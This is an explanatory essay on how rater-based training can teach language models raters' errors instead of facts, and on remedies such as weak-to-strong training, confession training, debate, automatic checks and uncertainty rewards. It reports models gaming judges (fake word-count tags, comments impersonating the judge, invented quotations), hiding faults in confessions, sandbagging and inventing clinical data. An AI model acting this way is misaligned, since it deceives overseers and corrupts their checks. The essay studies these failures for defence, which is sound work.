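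The same pretraining also makes raters easier to imitate, because it gives language models a lot of information about what people tend to believe. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expected future models to have especially prominent representations of human behaviour. The argument from simplicity therefore supports the view that a model learns the facts when the answer is already easy to find in the model and the raters' mistakes are irregular, and that it learns the raters' judgement when their mistakes follow a pattern, as they do when the raters all use the same encyclopedia.

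### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the raters:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then used its predictions as labels for new questions. This model was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best performance it could reach.

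They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here, the ceiling is the performance of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and that copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0.

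On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. An extra term in the training loss raised this to nearly 80%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the term as reinforcing the student's confidence in its own predictions. The results were much poorer when the student had to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred. That task is the closest to fitting a reward model, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

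A student that beats its supervisor can't simply have learned to predict the supervisor. But the share of the gap recovered doesn't measure how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copied. If the supervisor gets 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right and the student gets 750, the student might be right on all 600 of those and on 150 of the supervisor's 400 mistakes, repeating the other 250. Or it might be right on 500 of the 600 and on 250 of the mistakes, repeating only 150. Both students recover the same share of the gap, but the second is much less like a human simulator.

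Later work suggests the advantage is fragile. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found on an image-recognition benchmark that students recovered a smaller share of the gap as the supervisor became weaker relative to them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived limits that depend on the supervisor's accuracy, and warned that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations for the student's success in which the student has an advantage the supervisor lacks, such as training that stops before the student has absorbed all the supervisor's errors. A developer who trains for longer could lose that advantage.

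Another explanation is that weak labels draw out what the student already learned in pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops such a theory, but it assumes that the student already has the relevant knowledge. Under this theory, training on the encyclopedia's labels would not produce 1874 if the student had never encountered the date or any evidence for it.

*Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which weak labels to trust, and describes the method as nearly lossless. It notes that student models in earlier studies performed worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the test questions differ from the training questions. The Aldermoor misprint produces confidently wrong labels.

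Burns and colleagues acknowledge two further reasons for caution. A small model's mistakes may be harder for a large model to imitate than people's mistakes would be. The large models had also been trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out.

### Reading truth from internal states

If a model's internal states contain the right answer, a developer might be able to read it there instead of relying on the model's output. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The developer records this activity while the model processes statements known to be true or false, trains the probe to tell the two apart, and then applies it to new statements.

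The probe can have the same problem as the training data. If raters would accept every true statement in the probe's training set and reject every false one, the probe might be detecting either truth or what people would accept. It could classify all the held-out statements correctly and still classify 1847 as true. Distinguishing the two requires divergence cases in the probe's training or test set, with labels from a better source.

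Other probes need no labels and look for a pattern that takes opposite values for a claim and its denial, since exactly one of the two is true. By Wright's negation argument, a pattern that follows raters' warrant should fail this check on questions where raters have no evidence, because they have warrant for neither the claim nor its denial. In the misprint case, however, raters accept 1847 and reject its denial, so their judgement passes the check just as the truth does.

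A model can contain useful information that is hard to isolate. Sharma and colleagues got some out of their reward model simply by asking for truth, but Fein and colleagues found no clean way to remove agreement with users' mistakes. A probe that detects deliberately planted deception also failed to detect the misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A developer can also ask the model about itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which models' reports about themselves had a causal link to their internal states. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when researchers described a situation and asked models directly how they would behave, the answers were almost unrelated to the models' actual behaviour (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). Asking models to compare two situations raised the correlation to 0.22. The direct reports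 also tended to understate harmful behaviour. Much of the remaining signal seemed to be about AI assistants in general rather than the particular model, so these reports would be poor evidence of what one model had learned.

### Training a model to report its faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking to give better reports about answers it has just produced. After its main answer, the model receives an instruction to write a "confession". In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

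A separate reward model scores the confession for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the assessment and the coverage of uncertainties. This score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

In tests intended to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke its instructions. That share would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

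OpenAI also trained a model against a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

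Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, attribute this to honesty being the easiest way to earn the confession reward. A judge may miss a wrong word count but can easily check it once the model admits it. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the fault earns more reward on average whenever the judge would accept the admission more than half the time.

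That reasoning works for word counts because the admission is easy to verify. Suppose instead that the fault is subtle, so the judge would overlook it 97% of the time but would understand and accept an honest account of it only 90% of the time. Leaving the fault out of the confession now earns more. The confession reward has become another approval signal, with the judge as the rater, and the best strategy is to report only the faults the judge would recognise. The same could happen with facts. If a model confessed that it gave 1847 although the bridge opened in 1874, a judge relying on the misprinted encyclopedia might mark the confession as inaccurate.

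It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The main change was that, when the model had misbehaved, it more often reported a failed objective instead of being unsure whether it had misbehaved. It may simply have checked its work more thoroughly. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, including cases where the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that has learned only the wrong year wouldn't know its answer was wrong, so it couldn't confess the error.

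Other results support the concern about judges. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used an AI judge to find reports that described a model's general behaviour, such as "I give false information", and not just its training examples. Human raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's classifications of reports as general. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for checking work that AI agents do for payment, gave AI judges 30 pairs of self-reports with the same wording, one about sound work and the other about defective work. No judge approved the honest report more often than the dishonest one, and none could have told them apart without further evidence. Some judges still approved most of the defective work, and one approved 96.7% of it.

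Further training may also change what a model admits. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of their failures was unstable under reinforcement learning in a controlled setting, though it makes no claim about how common this is in products. *Split Personality Training* trains a separate set of weights to report honestly and keeps them switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training these weights therefore can't change the main answers, but someone still has to judge whether the reports are right.

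### Tests that developers can run now

A developer can find out whether a model learned the facts or the raters' judgement by training it on weaker raters' labels, then testing it on held-out questions that stronger checkers can settle. Researchers call a related setup "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the weaker and the stronger people.

Suppose town records confirm the encyclopedia's dates for 1,000 bridges and show that it misprints the dates of 300 others. The developer sets aside 200 of the misprinted entries for testing and trains three copies of the same model. The first learns from raters' labels on the 1,000 correct entries. The second also gets raters' labels on the remaining 100 misprinted entries. The third trains on the same 1,100 entries as the second, but with labels from the town records. Each copy then answers the 200 test questions.

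| Training labels | True year | Encyclopedia's year | Another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 110 | 40 | 50 |
| Raters, correct entries only | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| Raters, with 100 misprints | 60 | 125 | 15 |
| Town records | 150 | 20 | 30 |

The copy trained on correct entries gives the true year more often than the raters' answer, 120 times to 50. Adding 100 misprints reverses this, although they make up only 9% of the labels. The copy trained on the town records shows that the model can produce the true year for at least 150 of the test bridges, so ignorance alone can't explain the second copy's 60. If that copy had also given the true year only 60 times, the model might not have had the information.

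The developer also has to check that the model could have imitated the raters. If it has never seen the encyclopedia, it can't reproduce the misprints, so their absence from its answers isn't evidence that it learned the facts. The developer can either include the encyclopedia entry in every prompt, or ask the model separately what the encyclopedia gives for each bridge and count only the bridges for which it answers that question correctly.

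Software tasks allow a close copy of the diamond example. A developer can train a model to report whether an installation succeeded, using cases where the raters' log is complete, and then test it on cases where the log omits an error message that the model received. Pairs of cases that differ only in what the raters can see are especially informative. If the model reports a failure when the log shows it but reports success when the log omits it, the model is behaving like a human simulator. The same pairs can test confessions, provided the developer knows about every hidden fault and the confession's judge doesn't.

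These tests are worth repeating with raters who have different resources, such as three minutes, an hour or access to an archive, and with versions of the model saved at different points in training. If the model favours the correct answer over the raters' answer only when the raters are nearly as accurate as the gold labels, or only early in training, the developer shouldn't rely on it for questions far beyond what the raters can judge.

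The stronger checkers also have limits. A model that had learned to predict what an archivist would conclude would do well when tested against the town records, just as the thorough imitator did in the vault. The developer could then test the model on bridges where a surveyor's notebook corrects the records. Eventually the better sources run out, and the developer has no way to check the model's answers about a bridge whose records have all burned.

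## Changing the signal so that it depends more on truth

Training can reliably reward the Aldermoor bridge's true year, 1874, over the misprinted 1847 only if the reward depends in some way on the bridge's real history. A developer can give raters better sources and more help, replace the raters with an automatic check, or save the most reliable verdicts for answers that training is likely to exploit. A developer can also change the reward for admitting doubt. Most of these remedies help, but they usually move the gap between truth and warrant to harder questions instead of closing it.

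### More time and expert raters

The readers in Wen and colleagues' study would probably have caught some of the invented evidence they accepted if they had been given more than three minutes per passage. Extra time wouldn't help the Aldermoor rater, who needs a new source, just as a historian who distrusts the encyclopedia's dates needs to check the town records.

Access to the right evidence can greatly improve people's accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people hard questions about science-fiction stories and gave them one right and one wrong answer to choose from. People who hadn't seen the story chose correctly 60% of the time. Pang and colleagues (2022) reported that readers with the text got 89% of the hard questions right. The two groups differed in other ways, so the 29-point gap is only a rough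 measure of how much the text helped.

The main drawback of using experts is the time they need. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 labels about bridges, and an ordinary rater takes five minutes per label while an archivist takes an hour. The raters would need about 833 hours and the archivist 10,000. Sending only 500 labels to the archivist would reduce the archivist's time to 500 hours. But if misprints have made 2% of the labels wrong and the developer picks the 500 at random, the archivist will find only about 10 of the 200 wrong labels. That is enough to estimate the error rate roughly, but about 190 errors will remain in the training data.

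Labels also go out of date. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that developers typically collect human labels separately from training. As the model changes, the labels increasingly describe answers it no longer gives.

Expert labels also inherit any mistakes in the experts' own sources.

### Critiques written by a model

Critiques are a form of help that takes fewer resources. A model points out possible faults before the rater judges the answer. Checking a specific objection, such as "this program fails on an empty list", is easier than searching the whole program for faults. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. They also cite evidence that larger models are better critics but produce answers that are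 harder to criticise, so better critiques may only make up for the faults being harder to find.

Their own experiments used language models as judges on programming problems and abstract logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge saw both the problem and the solution, so the critic's job was to help it check the solution. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions that only the proposer had argued for.

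The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected right solutions about as often as before. This improvement is useful for approval training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument did not measurably change the verdicts.

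In the other two pairings, the critics made no difference. They were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less often once a critic had given an opinion, which they treated as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps when the critic is the better classifier and the judge verifies its claims, though they acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Still, a developer can measure both conditions on questions with gold labels before collecting critiques on the rest.

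### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models this way in 2018, assuming that defending a lie is harder than refuting one.

Khan and colleagues tested debate on their story questions, giving the story to the debaters but not the judges. Software marked the quotations that matched the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. They also ran sessions in which the judge questioned a single model, which argued for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong answer in the other half.

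| Judge | Question only | One model arguing | Two models debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |
| Language model | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping the ones that a model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when one model argued alone. That drop in accuracy is a concern for ordinary approval training, where a model usually argues for its answer unopposed.

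The debaters in this experiment had evidence that the judges lacked, so part of the gain came from showing judges passages of the story. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the text. Human judges who saw a debate were correct 88% of the time, no better than the 89% that Pang and colleagues report for people who read the story. In the Aldermoor case, a debater with the town records could quote the entry for 1874 and give the rater grounds to accept it. If both debaters had only the encyclopedia, the rater would probably never learn of the misprint.

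*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in which the models had no hidden text. People chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a short debate. When people instead questioned a single model, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

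The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but judges who start below 50% could improve just by guessing. The percentages imply 92 judges, and that many people guessing could score up to about 10 points above or below 50%. The debates therefore moved judges away from their mistakes but did not clearly make them reliable. Pooling verdicts in votes weighted by confidence helped more, raising group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Keeping only verdicts that met a confidence threshold of 85 out of 100 also raised accuracy, from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

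Debate failed to help most of the language models that Carro and colleagues used as judges. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. It also fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although that drop wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. A developer who wants to replace human judges with a cheaper model therefore can't rely on the results from human judges.

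#### Training on the verdicts

None of these experiments trained a model on the judge's verdicts, which is where a weak judge does the most damage. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the verdicts.

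The model in training played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used reference answers to measure accuracy but not to reward either role.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which was also slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%). A model rewarded directly for matching the reference answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without reference answers can't tell when to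 stop training.

This result depended on keeping the critic's comments short. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every exchange by writing long comments, which the judge tended to favour. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it earned reward only when the solver lost votes. With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations, and the judge often believed them.

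Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions at once, as ordinary RLHF does with raters. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw only one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found model judges of mathematics easy to exploit, and the successful exploits in that study were ordinary wrong solutions, which a filter for suspicious comments wouldn't catch.

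Debate training makes the reward depend more on truth if a capable critic can point to something the judge can check. So far the evidence for it comes from mathematics, where the judge could in principle work out the answer from the page. Debate training also took more steps to reach its peak.

### Automatic checks

The model that reached 77.3% was trained with a verifiable reward, which it earned by matching a reference answer rather than by persuading a judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers compare mathematical answers with known solutions and compile and test generated programs. They can then reward huge numbers of answers without anyone reading them.

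An automatic check removes the rewards for charm, length and confident prose, at least when only the final answer counts. But somebody still chose the evidence it relies on. A reference answer records an earlier judgment, and unit tests cover only some of the ways a program might fail. If a developer fills the answer key from the misprinted encyclopedia, the software will reward 1847 every time, whereas a rater might have remembered the bridge's centenary and caught the error.

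OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, shows how often such evidence can be wrong. The benchmark uses tests to decide whether a model has solved each of its 500 programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI had selected problems with high failure rates, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even if every other problem were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the set. In each of them, the tests can reject a correct program. If developers used such tests for training, a model would lose reward for a correct solution and might learn to meet the tests' mistaken requirements instead.

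Tests can also accept wrong programs, as the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. More tests reduce this problem. Elasky and colleagues used CodeContests+, a version of an older programming benchmark whose new tests accept fewer wrong programs and more correct ones. This makes their labels closer to the truth, but a program that passes can still fail on an input nobody thought to test.

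A third kind of check compares an answer with retrieved documents, but a supporting quotation doesn't make a claim true, as GopherCite's answers about Red Bull showed. Requiring a search for sources that contradict the answer helps only if the search can find one.

Automatic checks have other limits. Most compare only the final answer, so a model can earn full reward for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also found that the model trained on reference answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones. This gap was larger than with a model judge, and they don't know why.

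Many questions have no check of this kind. Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks that have several acceptable outcomes. The same is true of explanations of why the Aldermoor arches have lasted, forecasts of events years away, and advice whose effects nobody will measure. For such questions, some developers reward answers on which many samples from the same model agree. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards backed by less independent evidence are more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation. For example, a model that has learned 1847 may well give that answer in all of a hundred samples, whether or not it is correct.

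### Rewarding honest uncertainty

When evidence is weak, the best answer may be "I don't know", but ordinary grading discourages it. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) make this point about verifiable rewards in *Honesty over Accuracy*, citing *Why language models hallucinate* by Kalai and colleagues (2025), among others.

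Telling a trained model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't undo its habit of answering when it should abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 leading models that a wrong answer carried a penalty of up to 100 points and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, even when abstaining would have improved their expected score.

#### A penalty for wrong answers

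Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the reward during training. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a penalty L. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

average reward for answering = p − (1 − p)L

Answering pays when this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if:

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 10 it is about 91%. With no penalty the threshold is 0, because guessing never lowers the score. The penalty lets a developer decide how much confidence is enough, whereas a rater asked "Would you stand behind it?" has to decide that alone. A developer could set a low penalty for bridge dates and a high one for drug doses.

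Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with different penalties on hard mathematics problems.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only one point. With the penalty of 10, the model lost about three right answers for each error prevented. That tradeoff makes sense if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but it would make the model a poor homework helper. On a set of logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every one.

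A single model trained to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated varied its abstention rate by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A developer who wants different standards for bridges and medicines may therefore need more than one model.

#### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer together with its confidence, and reward both. Write c for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence. The reward is:

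reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right.

- **It states 60%.** A right answer earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.6² = −0.36. The average is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36.
- **It states 100%.** A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20.

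Bluffing costs 0.16 on average. The same calculation for any probability p and any stated confidence q simplifies to:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, so a model earns the most by stating its confidence accurately. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. A model therefore gains nothing by choosing an answer it expects to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it, which would earn 0.

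The logarithmic score also rewards accurate confidence, but it lacks this property because its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the squared term, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for other bounded scoring rules that reward accurate confidence.

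They trained a small model on questions that require facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the examples. Accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary right-or-wrong training and 62.1% with the new reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points with ordinary training and 3 with the new reward. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 after training with the new reward. The improvement partly carried over to new subjects, but a 21-point gap would still mislead many users.

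#### Why both methods need gold labels

Both rewards depend on a person or program to decide which answers are right. If raters decide, the model learns to report how likely they are to accept its answer.

Suppose that, given a model's information, the correct answer is about 90% likely to be 1874, but the answer key is 95% likely to say 1847. Under the squared-error reward, answering 1847 with 95% confidence gets an average reward of about 0.90, while the honest reply, 1874 with 90% confidence, gets about −0.72. The abstention penalty has the same problem, because the model would answer 1847 at any penalty below 19. As with confession training, these methods reward honesty only when the judge can recognise it.

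These methods are most useful on questions that have a reliable answer key but that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. They reduce the harm from unsupported guesses, which ordinary approval training often rewards. They don't correct errors in the key, so they don't help where the key differs from the truth.

### Choosing which answers to check before optimising

Every remedy so far needs some reliable verdicts, but a random sample can easily miss rare errors, as the example of the archivist's 500 labels showed. Stopping training early limits the damage from those errors but doesn't remove them from the reward. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which answers experts should label before a developer optimises a model against an inexpensive judge.

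Developers often label a sample of the starting model's answers. The judge may agree with the experts on nearly all of these and still overrate a few rare answers. Optimisation then makes the rare answers common. The researchers propose sampling closer to where training would lead:

1. Work out which answers the model would give if the developer optimised it against the current judge.
2. Consider every reward that differs from the judge's by less than some chosen amount. For each answer, find the highest probability that training on any of those rewards would give it.
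3. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draw the answers for experts to label from the result, which the researchers call the envelope.
4. Use the labels to correct the judge, then optimise the original model against the corrected judge.

In practice, a developer can sample from a model optimised against the judge and keep its less probable answers more often. The researchers prove that the envelope gives the best worst-case coverage of the answers that training might favour. The proof assumes that both the true reward and the corrected one are close to the current judge's scores, and a developer usually can't verify this.

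The method was tested on agreement with false beliefs. A user stated a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the model could give either that answer or the correct one. The starting model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The judge, another language model, was instructed to reward agreement with the user.

| Reward used | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 3.1% |
| Original judge | 37.7% |
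| Judge corrected with 256 labels on the starting model's answers | More than 33% |
| Judge corrected with 256 labels on answers from the envelope | 2.1% |

The difference comes from which answers the experts label. Only about 8 of 256 answers from the starting model are wrong, so most of the labels just confirm correct answers. Half the answers from the envelope are wrong and overrated by the judge. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting model.

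This test isolates the question of which answers to label, but it is very simplified. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers calculated the effect of optimisation directly instead of training a model. The correction also changed only the scores of labelled answers, whereas in practice a developer hopes that correcting some answers will improve how the judge scores similar ones.

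A second test did involve training. A small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge rewarded complete notes. This encouraged the model to invent vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training when the eight notes came from the starting model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues used a stronger language model instead of physicians to label the notes, so the result shows better agreement with that model and not necessarily better notes.

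The method would help less with scattered misprints. A model that follows the encyclopedia gives the right date for 98% of the bridges, so the archivist would spend most of the 500 hours confirming correct answers. The developer could start with questions where optimisation changed the model's answer. If the starting model often gave 1874 and the optimised one gives 1847, that bridge's date is worth checking in the archive. This search would still miss any misprint that the model already repeated before training.

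### Matching remedies to tasks

Developers can add models of what raters believed, or penalties for agreeing with false premises, to several of these remedies, but they still have to find out the facts themselves. The table suggests where to start for different tasks and which divergence cases will remain.

| Kind of task | Remedy to try first | Divergence cases that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known final answer | Reference answers, with a penalty for errors or a reward for accurate confidence | Wrong entries in the answer key |
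| Programming | A broad set of tests, with repeated audits of correct programs that fail | Correct programs that the tests reject, and wrong ones that fail only on untested inputs |
| Questions about a document that raters can read | Enough time to read it, with a critique or debate if it is long | Errors in the document itself |
| Dates, doses and other recorded facts | Expert labels from independent sources, aimed at answers that training favours | Mistakes that the experts' sources share, and facts whose records have gone |
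| Long technical arguments | Expert raters with one critique, after testing that the critic is better than they are at spotting errors | Faults that neither the critic nor the expert can find, and invented faults that the expert believes |
| Replies to users who state a false belief | Labels on the agreeing answers that the judge overrates | False beliefs that the experts share with the user |
| Forecasts | A reward for accurate confidence once the outcome is known | Events too distant to settle before training ends |
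| Tone and literary style | Preferences from the intended readers | None about taste, but factual claims in the text still need a separate check |
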